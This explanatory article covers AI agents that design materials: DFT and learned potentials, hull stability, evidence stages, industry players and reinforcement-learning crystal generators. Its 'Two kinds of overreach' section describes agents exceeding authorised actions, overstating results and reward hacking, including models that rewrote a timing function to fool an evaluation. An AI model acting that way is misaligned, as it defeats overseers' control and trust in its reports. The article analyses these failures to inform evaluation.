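# AI agents that design new materials and devices: aims, risks of overreach and evaluation

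## What does it mean for an AI agent to design a material or a device?

A design agent is a language model that plans in steps, calls tools such as databases, simulators or laboratory equipment, and uses the results to propose a material or device. It starts from a *target property*, which is a measurable behaviour and the value it must reach. A chipmaker might want a dielectric (an electrical insulator) that conducts heat well, because the insulating layers in a chip tend to trap heat from the transistors. The agent returns a *candidate*, meaning a material or device that nobody has yet made and measured.

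"Design" is a generous word for what an AI agent does when it proposes a new material. An architect designs a house using bricks and methods that builders already know, but a proposed material may have no workable recipe or may turn into something else in the furnace, and the evidence for it is usually a calculation. How well the word fits a given case depends on how accurate such calculations usually are and on what laboratory work followed.

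### What fixes a property

*Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids* (Bartel, 2022) defines a crystal by its composition, which is the elements it contains and their proportions, and its structure, which is the repeating arrangement of its atoms. Crystals with the same composition can have very different properties. Diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, but diamond is an electrical insulator that carries heat better than almost any other solid, while graphite conducts electricity and is soft enough to write with.

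Bartel's definition fits an ideal crystal. Processing gives a real material features that its chemical formula does not record, such as grain size, trapped impurities, cracks and strain. Plunging red-hot steel into water makes it hard and brittle, while cooling the same steel slowly makes it soft. Mannan, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable Materials Discovery in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a model that predicts that a certain mixture, heated to 1100 °C and then cooled at 1 °C per second, yields a certain phase (a region of matter with one composition and structure). The heating and cooling are part of that prediction, so an experiment that cools the mixture ten times faster does not test it.

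A device adds geometry and puts several materials in contact. A transistor has a semiconducting channel, a thin insulating film over it and metal contacts. Its behaviour depends on the material and thickness of each layer and on the boundaries between layers. Boundaries are hard to calculate. On one face of a silicon crystal, for example, the outermost atoms rearrange into a large repeating pattern, but older formula-based models of the forces between atoms wrongly favour the unrearranged surface (Abdul Nasir, Kavak and colleagues, 2026, *Materials Informatics Across the Length Scales*). For the heat-conducting dielectric, the conductivity of a thick block is therefore only one factor, because a film of an excellent conductor still cools a chip poorly if heat cannot cross the boundary between the film and the silicon.

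### Screening, inverse design and agents

The older way to look for a material by computer is screening, in which a researcher calculates a property for each structure on a list and keeps the ones that pass. Inverse design starts from the target property and looks for a structure that has it. The main reason to use it is that there are too many possible materials to screen. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions*, estimate that people have tested about 10<sup>5</sup> combinations of elements in experiments and simulated about 10<sup>7</sup>, while simple chemical rules allow upwards of 10<sup>10</sup> materials with four elements. For alloys, Hu and Turlo (2026), in *OptiMat Alloys*, count 2,211 ways to pair 67 metallic elements and over 9.6 million ways to choose five of them. If the proportions may vary in steps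 of 1%, eight-element alloys alone give up to 10<sup>54</sup> compositions, which is too many even to list.

In practice, the two approaches overlap considerably. An inverse-design program usually proposes structures, perhaps with a generative model (one trained to output new examples resembling its training data), and then needs a forward calculation to check whether they have the wanted property. Any errors in that calculation therefore affect inverse design too. They may even be more common among the structures it selects, because a search for extreme values also favors structures whose properties the calculation most overestimates.

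An agent differs from a predictive model because it uses the result of one task to choose the next. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "reactive" if it does one task, such as estimating a property from a structure, and then stops.

OptiMat Alloys, which Hu and Turlo built at Empa, a Swiss federal laboratory for materials, is a small, clear example of how such an agent works. A user asks about an alloy in ordinary language. The language model checks that the question is within its scope, searches a database of earlier results, asks the user for any missing information, such as the crystal structure, and then chooses among seven tools, feeding the output of one into the next. The tools do the physics calculations. One builds a block of atoms that imitates a random mixture, then shifts the atoms until the forces on them nearly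 vanish, a step called relaxation. Others calculate stiffness or thermal expansion. Hu and Turlo wrote the simulation procedures and critical settings into the tools' code, where the language model cannot change them.

Under this division of labour, an agent can fail because the tools compute the wrong number or because the language model specifies the wrong computation. Hu and Turlo tested six language models on ten tool-calling tasks, and the best three scored 95 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 90, losing points mainly on a task with an ambiguous record number, where it should have asked the user instead of calling a tool. OptiMat Alloys has modest aims. The user picks the alloy, and Hu and Turlo offer the results for screening and generating hypotheses. A design agent in the full sense chooses for itself what to compute next, based on the target property.

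### What the tools calculate, at what cost and with what error

Quantum mechanics determines the energy of a crystal, but nobody can solve its equations exactly for more than a handful of electrons. The standard approximation is density functional theory (DFT), which works with the density of the electrons in space instead of tracking them all jointly. It puts the difficult part of the problem into one term, the exchange-correlation functional, for which physicists have devised many approximate formulas. Two common ones in materials research are PBE, which is older and takes less computation, and r2SCAN, which is newer and usually more accurate. From the resulting energies, researchers can calculate the forces on the atoms, their resting positions, the material's stiffness and many other properties. Riebesell and colleagues report that DFT takes up to 45% of the core hours on Archer2, a British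 national supercomputer.

Conventional DFT is slow because the amount of computation grows with about the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms takes about eight times the work. In *Thermal Conductivity Limits of MoS2 and MoSe2* (2025), one calculation of the forces on a set of atoms took about 90 minutes on four data-centre graphics processors.

A *surrogate* is a fast learned model that replaces a slow calculation or an experiment. The most important kind here is the *interatomic potential*, which predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. Developers train learned potentials mostly on DFT results. *ILMlip* (2026) notes that the computation they require grows, in principle, only in proportion to the number of atoms. "Universal" potentials are trained on data from most of the periodic table, so users don't have to assemble a training set. In the study of MoS2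 and MoSe2, learned potentials took between 0.05 and 5 seconds on ordinary processors to do a job that took DFT 90 minutes.

Headline speed-ups should be read with some care, though. *Systematic global structure search of bismuth-based binary systems under pressure* (2025) reports that relaxing 260 random structures takes 140,000 processor hours with DFT and an estimated 0.27 hours with a learned potential, a ratio of about half a million. But the DFT calculations for training the potential took between 180,000 and 500,000 processor hours for each pair of elements. That was worthwhile because the search then evaluated some three billion structures per pair. The gain is smaller when the final relaxation still requires DFT. *Perfumer* (2026), an agent framework in which a learned potential does the rough relaxation and DFT finishes it, cut the total time for 553 structures from 277.8 hours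 to 101.1, a factor of 2.75. An agent that checks every structure properly probably gains something closer to that.

The accuracy of DFT depends on the property being calculated. It predicts geometry well. *Balanced and broadly-normed meta-generalized gradient approximation* (2026) finds that r2SCAN misses measured lattice parameters, the dimensions of a crystal's repeating unit, by 0.67% on average. DFT is much less accurate for the band gap, which is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current and must be large in a good insulator. For gallium phosphide, *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development* (2026) lists band gaps of 1.60 electronvolts (eV) from PBE and 1.82 eV from r2SCAN, against a measured 2.35 eV.

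Energies fall somewhere in between. They are usually reported as formation energies, the change in energy when a compound forms from its pure elements, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets*, compared DFT with experiment for 1,234 compounds and found an average error of 164 meV per atom for PBE and 87 for r2SCAN. These errors are large, but they partly cancel when one compares similar compounds. For 135 reactions that form three-element oxides from two-element oxides, Bartel cites an error of only 24 meV per atom with a functional of PBE's type.

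A potential trained on DFT reproduces DFT's errors. According to *Technical Note on Matlantis PFP v9* (2026), r2SCAN misses experimental formation energies by 80 to 84 meV per atom, and a potential trained on r2SCAN misses them by 81 to 93. Benchmarks that score potentials against a DFT database do not measure this error relative to experiment. Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, ran fourteen universal potentials on 1.45 million ordered metallic compounds and found average errors of 18 to 127 meV per atom relative to one such database. They also compared three DFT databases that use the same functional. These differed from one another by 6 to 8 meV per atom on a typical structure, but by 16 to 30 on average because a minority of entries disagree badly. On this class of compounds, the best potentials reproduce DFT about as well as one DFT database reproduces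 another.

An interatomic potential predicts energies and forces, so it can help estimate how well a crystal conducts heat, but it doesn't give a band gap. To find out whether the crystal insulates, as the dielectric must, an agent has to call DFT or a surrogate trained for that purpose.

### Energy above the hull

A search normally checks whether a candidate material would be stable before checking whether it has the target property. A compound may be able to lower its energy by separating into other compounds. The *energy above the hull* is how much higher the material's energy is than that of the lowest-energy mixture of known competing phases with the same overall composition.

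The term "energy above the hull" comes from a graph of every known phase of elements A and B, with composition on the horizontal axis and formation energy per atom on the vertical. The lower part of the convex hull is the line a string would follow if stretched tightly under the points. Phases on this line are stable against separation into other phases, and any other phase's energy above the hull is its height above the line.

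Suppose that A and B on their own sit at 0, and that the one known compound, AB, sits at −0.50 eV per atom. An agent proposes A<sub>3</sub>B, with a calculated energy of −0.22 eV per atom. The best competing mixture with three A atoms for each B is half pure A and half AB, counted by atoms:

½ × 0 + ½ × (−0.50) = −0.25 eV per atom

The candidate lies −0.22 − (−0.25) = 0.03 eV per atom above the hull. Now suppose that another compound, A<sub>2</sub>B at −0.45 eV per atom, exists but was missing from the agent's reference list. The best mixture becomes one quarter pure A and three quarters A<sub>2</sub>B:

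¼ × 0 + ¾ × (−0.45) ≈ −0.34 eV per atom

With the full list, the same candidate is about 0.12 eV above the hull, although its structure and calculated energy have not changed. A screen that keeps everything within 0.05 eV of the hull would accept it with the short list and reject it with the full one.

Any error from a missing phase makes the candidate look more stable than it is, because adding a phase can lower the convex hull but never raise it. Riebesell and colleagues note that each new phase can therefore move a material previously counted as stable off the hull. The risk is greatest in little-studied mixtures of elements, which is also where searches for new materials tend to go. An optimiser can exploit incomplete hulls even if nobody intended it to.

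A<sub>3</sub>B also has a negative formation energy, but this does not guarantee that it is stable. Of 85,014 compounds that Bartel drew from the Materials Project, a large open database of DFT results, 46,582 have negative formation energies but are unstable against separation into other phases.

The energies themselves also contain errors. Huang and colleagues find that Fe<sub>2</sub>O<sub>3</sub>, the iron oxide familiar from rust, lies 16.7 meV per atom above the hull with PBE and on the hull with r2SCAN. Riebesell and colleagues call the zone where a model's average error exceeds the distance to the hull the "triangle of peril", since an error there can change whether a structure is classed as stable. The best potential in their comparison was right about 80% of the time when it labelled a structure stable, in a test set where only about 15% of structures were. That makes it a very useful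 filter, but about one in five of the structures it labels stable are false positives. These labels were checked against DFT calculations, not laboratory experiments.

Even a perfectly accurate hull would not show whether a material is *synthesizable*, meaning that a laboratory can make it by some practical route. The Materials Project's diagrams hold at absolute zero and zero pressure, according to its *Phase Diagrams (PDs)* documentation. Heat can favour a disordered arrangement of atoms, which a calculation on a small, ordered repeating unit leaves out. Conversely, Bartel points out that chemists have made many thousands of materials that DFT places above the hull. Such materials can be useful. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure but does not noticeably turn into it.

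### Stages of evidence

Drug developers have an agreed sequence of steps from molecule to approval. Mannan and colleagues observe that materials research has no such sequence, and that most AI work on materials stops after computing candidates and occasionally making one.

| Stage | What someone has done | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Named a composition and structure, or specified a device | A claim definite enough to test |
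| Computed | Simulated its stability or its target property | Agreement with known physics, within the error of the method |
| Made | Produced a sample and identified its structure | At least one working recipe |
| Measured | Recorded the target property on that sample | The first direct evidence about the property |
| Reproduced | Made and measured it again in an independent laboratory | Protection against contamination, faulty calibration and luck |
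| Manufactured | Produced it repeatedly at the needed scale and cost | Evidence about variation, yield and price |
| Qualified | Completed the documented testing that permits its use in a given product | Grounds for relying on it there |

The largest step is from computed to measured, because it replaces a model's prediction with a fact about an object. But most candidates can fail at several more steps. If a candidate had an 80% chance of passing each of the six steps after "proposed", an invented and optimistic figure, it would pass all six about one time in four.

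A stage applies to a particular claim, not to the material as a whole. A laboratory may have measured how well a new dielectric conducts heat, while its resistance to electrical breakdown has only been calculated. A device can be at the "proposed" stage even though every material in it has been used in manufacturing for decades. Qualification covers one use, so passing the tests for a telephone does not qualify a part for a jet engine.

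### Two kinds of overreach

Overreach in claims means claiming more than the evidence shows, and in this field it usually means describing a result in the language of a later stage. "Discovered a new material" suggests that the material exists, even if the evidence is a simulation. An accurate report for the candidate above would be that A<sub>3</sub>B lies 0.03 eV per atom above the hull of the phases in a named database, as calculated with a named functional. That statement stays true after somebody finds A<sub>2</sub>B, whereas "A<sub>3</sub>B is a nearly stable new compound" becomes false.

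An agent overreaches in action when it does something it was not authorised to do. An agent with permission to run simulations might order chemicals, or use far more computing time than it was allotted. In a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out, it might heat a furnace past the approved limit. Such actions are overreach even if they lead to an excellent candidate. An agent that uses only its permitted tools can still overstate its results by describing a poor candidate as a breakthrough.

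Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to capture, can produce either kind. Mannan and colleagues warn that a badly chosen reward at any intermediate step can send a series of automated experiments in the wrong direction. If the reward is a low energy above the hull, an agent can score as well by using a short reference list as by finding a stable compound. Zhang and colleagues cite software tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which some models rewrote the function that reported the time. This tampering deceived the evaluation and gave the models scores for performance they had not achieved.

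## Who wants such systems, and what do they want designed?

Companies that build design agents for materials tend to name chipmakers, aerospace firms and defence contractors as their customers. Engineers in these industries often need properties that rarely occur together, such as electrical insulation and good heat conduction, and the companies promise to find such combinations much faster than people have. The US government is funding similar efforts. So far, these efforts have mostly produced laboratories, software and candidate materials identified by calculation.

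### Superconductors

Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk started Periodic Labs in 2025 to combine language models, physics simulations and an automated laboratory. Fedus had led post-training at OpenAI, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, and Cubuk had led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind. In Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026), Cubuk says one of the company's goals is to discover new superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance. Contrary Research's profile, *Periodic Labs*, goes further and describes a high-temperature superconductor as the company's "north star".

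Every known superconductor works only below a critical temperature. According to TBPN Digest's *Periodic Labs emerges from stealth to build AI scientists for materials discovery* (2025), the record at ordinary pressure is around 135 kelvin (−138 °C), and Periodic Labs hopes to raise it toward 200 kelvin (−73 °C).

A new superconductor would need more than a higher critical temperature to be useful. Liquid nitrogen is cheap and boils at 77 kelvin, so it can already cool the record holder enough to superconduct. Yet most MRI scanners still use a niobium-titanium alloy in liquid helium at about 4 kelvin, largely because the alloy is easy to draw into long wires, while the high-temperature superconductors are brittle ceramics. An agent that targets only critical temperature could meet its target with a material that nobody can wind into a magnet.

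In 2023, a group in South Korea announced that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature. Other laboratories tried to reproduce the result and failed, as the trade magazine Chemical Processing recounts. According to TBPN Digest, Cubuk thinks Periodic's instruments would have caught the error quickly, because they measure a material's properties directly across a range of temperatures. That's plausible, but the makers of LK-99 had also measured a real sample. They misinterpreted the measurements, and an automated laboratory could make the same mistake.

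Periodic's first model, Neon, released in September 2026, interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, the series of peaks that appear when X-rays scatter off the regular planes of atoms in a crystal. Each crystal structure gives a characteristic pattern, so chemists use diffraction to check whether a furnace has produced the material they wanted. Neon has about a trillion parameters, and Periodic trained it further on data from its own laboratory, according to *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Periodic says that Neon beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built, but 机器之心 points out that only Periodic has reported this result. Training on data from Periodic's laboratory also gives Neon an advantage on a test from the same laboratory, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well Neon would do elsewhere.

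A program that reliably reads diffraction patterns would still be valuable. Powder from a furnace is often a mixture, and strong peaks from the main product can hide the weak peaks of an impurity. *PhaseMatcher* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined measured patterns of single phases into artificial patterns containing one to four phases, then tested whether programs could name every phase present. A conventional method, which matches the pattern against a library one phase at a time, identified every phase in 24% of cases. The paper's own model did so in 81% of cases, but in only 67% when there were four phases. An agent that mistakes an impurity for its target records a false success and may then plan its next experiments around it.

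### Dielectrics that carry heat away

Periodic's customers seem to want something more immediate than a superconductor. Midha (2025) writes in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that the company already works with customers in space, defence and semiconductors. He says it is helping semiconductor manufacturers with heat dissipation and training agents to automate simulations, but he doesn't name any customers or report any results. Midha also had a stake in the company's success, because he was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led Periodic's $300 million founding round.

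Investors have apparently become more optimistic since then. The *Periodic Labs* page on gentic.news, an aggregator, lists a valuation of $1.3 billion for the founding round and talks in March 2026 at a valuation of about $7 billion. Those talks are unconfirmed, and even a confirmed valuation would be a forecast about a business.

Discovered Materials has a narrower aim, which is to find dielectrics for chips that stack memory directly on top of logic instead of placing them side by side on a circuit board. The company argues in *Material Discovery Bench* that AI chips today lose most of their energy moving data between memory and logic, and that stacking would cut the energy used per bit by a factor of 10 to 100. The obstacle is that the insulating layers trap heat. On the same page, the company advertises a possible tenfold gain in "chip performance", which is a different quantity from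 energy per bit. Both figures are projections. The materials the company lists as discovered are candidates that language models found by computation in its benchmark, and it says it is now trying to make them.

A good dielectric for this purpose is hard to find because the requirements conflict. In a metal, mobile electrons carry both the current and most of the heat. An insulator has no such electrons, so vibrations of its atoms must carry the heat. These vibrations travel well only through stiff, orderly crystals, preferably made of light atoms. That is why diamond conducts heat over a thousand times better than silica glass, the traditional insulator in chips.

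But a dielectric between wires should also have a low permittivity, meaning it stores little charge when a voltage is applied across it, because stored charge slows signals and wastes energy. Diamond's permittivity is about 5.7, compared with 3.9 for silica. Manufacturers commonly lower permittivity by adding carbon or tiny pores, both of which impede heat. Good diamond films also usually grow at 700 °C or more, while the finished wiring underneath can withstand only about 400 °C during later steps. Films grown at lower temperatures tend to have small, disordered grains, which scatter the vibrations that carry heat.

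An agent that maximised only heat conduction would arrive at diamond, which is already known. A useful specification must also state the permittivity, maximum processing temperature and film thickness.

### Alloys for engines and materials for missiles

Radical AI, a New York company founded in 2024, works on alloys. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a system that screens billions of compositions, sends promising ones to a robotic laboratory and feeds the results back into its predictions. Joseph Krause, the chief executive, says the steps overlap, so the software may be reading publications and planning the next experiment while instruments are still examining the last sample. The company eventually wants to cover everything from discovery to manufacturing.

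According to Rock-Torcivia, the laboratory can make and characterise more than 25 alloys a day. That figure measures capacity, not whether any of the alloys beats one already in use. RTX Ventures led a $55 million funding round in July 2025. Its parent, RTX, owns the jet-engine maker Pratt & Whitney and the missile maker Raytheon, so it has an obvious use for better high-temperature materials.

Hotter gas generally makes a jet engine more efficient, but the gas in the hottest part of the engine is already above the melting point of the nickel alloys in the turbine blades. The blades survive because of internal cooling and ceramic coatings. Tungsten melts at 3,422 °C, about 2,000 °C higher than nickel, but it is also more than twice as dense, and a spinning blade must withstand forces proportional to its mass.

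Niobium has about the same density as nickel and melts at 2,477 °C, but it oxidises quickly in hot air. Adding aluminium, chromium or silicon can help form a protective oxide layer, though too much tends to make the alloy brittle. The blade must also resist creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load, and be tough enough at room temperature to survive a bird strike. Improving any one of these properties can easily ruin another.

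Defence engineers face a similar problem with the radome, the cover over a missile's radar antenna. A radome has to let radio waves through, which rules out metal. It must also withstand air pressure, rapid heating and raindrops that strike at several times the speed of sound. Fused silica transmits radio waves well and barely expands when heated, so it rarely cracks when the temperature changes suddenly, but it is fairly weak and rain erodes it. Silicon nitride is much stronger, but its permittivity is roughly twice as high, so it reflects more of the signal unless engineers match the wall's thickness closely to the wavelength. Permittivity also changes with temperature, so a wall that suits the radar on the ground may bend the beam in flight, causing the missile to miscalculate its target's position.

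Midha lists heat shields, magnets and superconductors among the things Periodic wants to discover. The company's robots mix and heat powders, a method that suits the search for a new ceramic or magnetic compound. It is less obviously suited to developing a turbine blade, whose strength depends on how the manufacturer casts and cools the metal as well as on its composition.

### The Genesis Mission

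The Trump administration created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific discovery. Chemical Processing describes it as a $5 billion programme across several agencies and reports that 278 teams, out of more than 5,000 applicants, received grants in July 2026. Dario Gil, an undersecretary at the Department of Energy, says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. This is a much more modest goal than some of the companies' promises, but it covers all American research, and there is no agreed way to measure research productivity.

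One of the grants went to Jianwei Sun, a physicist at Tulane University, whose team is looking for superconductors together with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They have $750,000 and nine months to show that AI speeds up the search, and success could bring up to $15 million more. The team will first search databases for materials that somebody has made but never reported testing for superconductivity. It will then recreate the most promising ones in its own furnaces and send the best samples to Oak Ridge. By March 2027, it hopes to have identified at least a handful of superconductors. Daniel Straus, a chemist on the team, describes the goal as compressing 10 or 20 years of work into that time.

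This is a sensible plan, partly because every material on the list has been made before, which avoids the question of synthesizability. For the same reason, though, success would not show that an AI can design a new superconductor. The plan is screening in the sense of the previous section, and the team would turn to materials that nobody has studied only if it won the second grant. To establish the speed-up, the team would need not only to find a handful of superconductors but also to estimate how many its chemists would have found in the same months without the software.

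Other government work is closer to building agents. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) announces a system of agents that runs a complex simulation method from start to finish, which is meant to let more scientists use the method. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the FORUM-AI project aims to build agents that help form hypotheses, run simulations and plan experiments. Argonne's system is a research tool, and FORUM-AI's agents would be too. Neither project's agents have designed a material so far, but they could matter a great deal to the scientists who use them.

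### How much faster?

The most specific figure in circulation is Rock-Torcivia's January 2026 claim that researchers with AI assistance make 44% more material discoveries. It is probably worthless as evidence. Rock-Torcivia credited it to a firm called Cypris R&D Intelligence and named no underlying study.

The same number, in almost the same words, was the headline result of a paper that Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT, circulated in November 2024. The paper claimed that a large, unnamed American company had given an AI tool in stages to 1,018 of its scientists. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked the preprint server that hosted it to withdraw it. Cypris may have an independent source for the 44%, but that would be a remarkable coincidence. AI may well help these researchers, by more or less than 44%,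 but until somebody produces another dataset, the figure should not count as evidence either way.

Cypris also suggests that AI could in some cases cut the usual 10 to 20 years of materials development to one or two. Most of that time comes after the discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that a material takes 15 years to reach the market, with three spent finding a candidate and measuring its main properties, and 12 on manufacturing and approval. If an agent does the first part ten times faster, the total falls to 12.3 years. Even instant discovery would leave 12. Reaching two years would also require manufacturing and approval to go at least six times faster, and a design agent that only finds candidates doesn't speed up either step.

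Laboratory throughput is easier to assess. At 25 alloys a day, Radical AI would need about three months to make one alloy from each of the 2,211 pairs of metals that Hu and Turlo counted. Making one from each of their 9.6 million sets of five metals would take more than a thousand years, and one composition per set is a very sparse sample. Robots therefore help most if the software selects interesting alloys for them to make.

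### Can experiments supply the missing data?

The main dispute is over whether the software can choose well. Latitude Media's *Inside a 300 million bet on AI for materials discovery* gives the sceptics' argument that AI struggles to predict beyond its training data, so it may be better at improving known materials than at finding entirely new ones. A room-temperature superconductor is a hard case because there are no examples to learn from, while a slightly better nickel alloy is much easier because metallurgists have measured thousands of similar alloys.

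Fedus and Cubuk agree that existing data are inadequate, and their laboratory is meant to fix this. Fedus said on a podcast, as reported by 机器之心, that two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions. A sentence such as "we synthesised this material" leaves out an enormous number of choices about the method. Researchers almost never publish failures, so a model trained on the literature learns almost entirely from successes. Midha adds that published formation energies are too noisy to train sufficiently predictive models. Periodic therefore runs its own experiments and records the hypothesis, procedure and outcome of each, including the failures. The company once asked its scientists to wear cameras in the laboratory, but they didn't like it and now record voice notes and upload their notebooks.

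This is a good answer to the complaint about noise and missing failures. It also fits Fedus's account that even a small laboratory, once running, produced more data than the scientists could interpret. Neon looks like an attempt to relieve that bottleneck.

Midha goes further, however, and writes that nature becomes the environment in which the models learn, and that anyone who predicts a material's properties and then makes it will know "definitively" whether the prediction was right. Experiments are rarely that clear. If the furnace yields the wrong powder, the material may be impossible to make, or the temperature may have been 50 degrees too low. A model that treats every failed synthesis as evidence against the material will learn to avoid some good materials. The laboratory can repeat the experiment under other conditions, but each repeat takes time and so reduces the speed that automation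 was meant to provide.

New data also help a model only with experiments similar to those that produced them. Thousands of measurements on oxide powders should improve its predictions about other oxide powders, but might help very little with a different class of compounds. To answer the sceptics, Periodic would have to use its robots to explore unfamiliar chemistry, where most attempts will probably fail, while customers are paying for help with heat in chips. The exploration and the customer work may still support each other. For example, dielectrics and superconductors are both often oxides, and some of the same equipment can make and examine both.

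More data would do little to speed up the work that follows discovery. An engine maker may hold a turbine alloy under load at high temperature for thousands of hours to measure its creep. Models can reduce this time by extrapolating from shorter tests, but only after somebody has run enough long ones to show that the extrapolation holds for that kind of alloy.

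## How does an agent get from a wanted property to a candidate material?

A design agent searches in a loop for candidate materials worth testing at length. The table below shows one pass through this loop for the heat-conducting dielectric.

| Step | What the language model decides | What a tool computes |
|---|---|---|
| Set constraints | Which properties the dielectric needs and what value each must reach | Usually nothing |
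| Search | Search terms, and which papers and records are relevant | Matching records and their stored values |
| Generate | Which elements to try and how many structures to request | New crystal structures |
| Relax | Whether a failed run deserves another attempt | The atoms' resting positions and the energy, from an interatomic potential |
| Compute properties | Which properties to compute, and in what order | Heat conduction, permittivity and so on, often from surrogates |
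| Check with DFT | Which candidates justify the cost, and the settings for each run | More accurate energies and properties |
| Rank | How to weigh one property against another | Scores and their order |
| Propose a synthesis | Starting materials, temperatures and times | Sometimes the energies of possible reactions |
| Learn from the result | What to try next | New weights for a surrogate or generator, if the system retrains one |

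The agents described below each cover only some of these steps.

### From a request to numbers

No tool can test whether a material "conducts heat well", so the language model first has to turn the request into numerical thresholds. In *Crystalyse*, Nduma, Park and Walsh (2025) gave their agent a complaint from an imaginary user whose indoor solar cell performed badly because the material's band gap was too small. The user did not say what gap would be large enough, so the agent chose 1.9 to 2.1 eV, which suits indoor lighting. The choice was sensible, but a wrong one would have spoiled every later step without producing an error message.

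Thresholds can also rule out good materials. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*, built an agent called DREAMS that screens metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals made of metal atoms joined by carbon-based molecules) to find ones that can capture carbon dioxide from wet flue gas. The pores must be wide enough to admit the gas, and a carbon dioxide molecule is about 3.3 ångströms across (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). But a cutoff of 3.3 ångströms would have excluded CALF-20, a framework that companies already use for carbon capture, so Chen and colleagues lowered it to 2.4. They knew to do so because they had a working material to compare against, which an agent looking for something with no precedent would lack.

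DREAMS also searches the literature. It retrieved more than 400,000 papers and linked them to entries in two crystal databases, then used other programs to reject damaged or implausible structures. Database errors are a hazard at this step because a calculation on a crystal with a missing atom usually runs normally but returns a wrong number. To test whether DREAMS catches such errors, Chen and colleagues planted faults that produced no error message. DREAMS scored 0.92 on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faulty and sound batches, while a simpler agent with the same tools scored 0.82.

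### Steering a crystal generator

If no known material meets the thresholds, the agent can ask a generative model for new ones. Many crystal generators are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to known crystals, scrambling the atoms' types and positions, and train the model to remove the noise. The trained model can start from pure noise and remove it over many steps until a crystal remains. *Open Materials Generation with Inference-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the training crystals are mostly ones that somebody has made or relaxed by computer, so the model learns to produce fairly stable structures without explicit instruction. This training does not make the model favor crystals that conduct heat.

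One way to steer the generator is to condition it on a property. During training, the developers attach the property's value to each crystal, so the model learns how the clean-up should differ between, say, a low and a high permittivity. They also leave the label off some of the time, so the same model learns to work without it. When generating, the program combines the two predictions:

noise to remove = prediction without label + *w* × (prediction with label − prediction without label)

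With *w* = 1, this is the labelled prediction. A larger *w* exaggerates the difference the label makes, which pushes the output harder toward the target but usually makes the results less varied. Microsoft's MatterGen works this way, and a laboratory has since made one of its candidates. But the developers need many crystals with known values of the property. If the requested value is far outside the range of those values, the model also has to extrapolate and may return something ordinary.

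Reinforcement learning needs only a program that can score a finished crystal. Park and Walsh (2025), in *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*, had a generator produce groups of crystals, scored each one and compared it with the rest of its group:

advantage = (crystal's score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

If four crystals score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The training program then makes the generator more likely to repeat the steps that led to the last crystal and less likely to repeat those that led to the first. Park and Walsh put only crystals with the same number of atoms in a group, because otherwise the comparison would partly measure how hard it is to build a large crystal.

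Park and Walsh's score rewarded stability, difference from known crystals, and diversity. When they removed the diversity term, the generator kept producing one favourable composition with slightly shifted atoms, and each version counted as a new structure. They estimated stability with an interatomic potential because DFT would have been far too slow. They report that the potential's errors stayed below 0.10 eV per atom for the crystals that matter, but that limit is at least as large as the distance above the hull that they accepted.

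Ganesh, Martiniani and Hennig (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, raised the share of generated structures that were new, distinct and nearly stable, as judged by computed energy, from 13.4% to 45.5%. They needed explicit guards to stop the generator from exploiting the score.

The generator can also be steered toward an electrical property. *Symmetry- and Property-Aware Crystal Generation with Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Materials Design* (Hsu, Bansil and Yan, 2026) uses a system called SPARC to look for crystals whose permittivity is the same in every direction within a plane but different at right angles to it. SPARC generates crystals, relaxes them with an interatomic potential, discards any that are unstable or already known, and scores the rest with a surrogate that predicts permittivity. Over 120 rounds of 30 scored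 crystals each, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Hsu and colleagues then repeated the training with a generator that places atoms freely instead of building symmetry in. It reached similar scores, but only 1.4% of its crystals had a symmetry that guarantees equal permittivity within the plane, compared with 50.1% for SPARC's usual generator. In the other 98.6%, the values were nearly equal by coincidence. The scores did not reveal this difference because they measured only how close the values were, not whether symmetry made them equal.

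SPARC contains no language model, but a design agent could call it as a tool. The language model would then mainly choose the score, and would need to do so carefully. SPARC's score also favours band gaps of 0.3 to 0.8 eV, while the insulator silica has a band gap of about 9 eV. An agent that used this score to find an insulator for chips would tend to select narrow-gap semiconductors, which leak current.

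### Crystalyse

Crystalyse covers the middle of the loop, from proposing formulas to ranking relaxed structures. A language model from OpenAI plans the work and calls four tools:

- SMACT checks whether a chemical formula makes sense, mainly by testing whether the electric charges of its ions can add up to zero. This takes less than a hundredth of a second.
- Chemeleon, a diffusion model, turns a formula into possible crystal structures.
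- MACE-MP0, a universal interatomic potential, relaxes each structure and calculates its energy.
- PyMatgen compares that energy with 271,617 entries from the Materials Project to find the energy above the hull.

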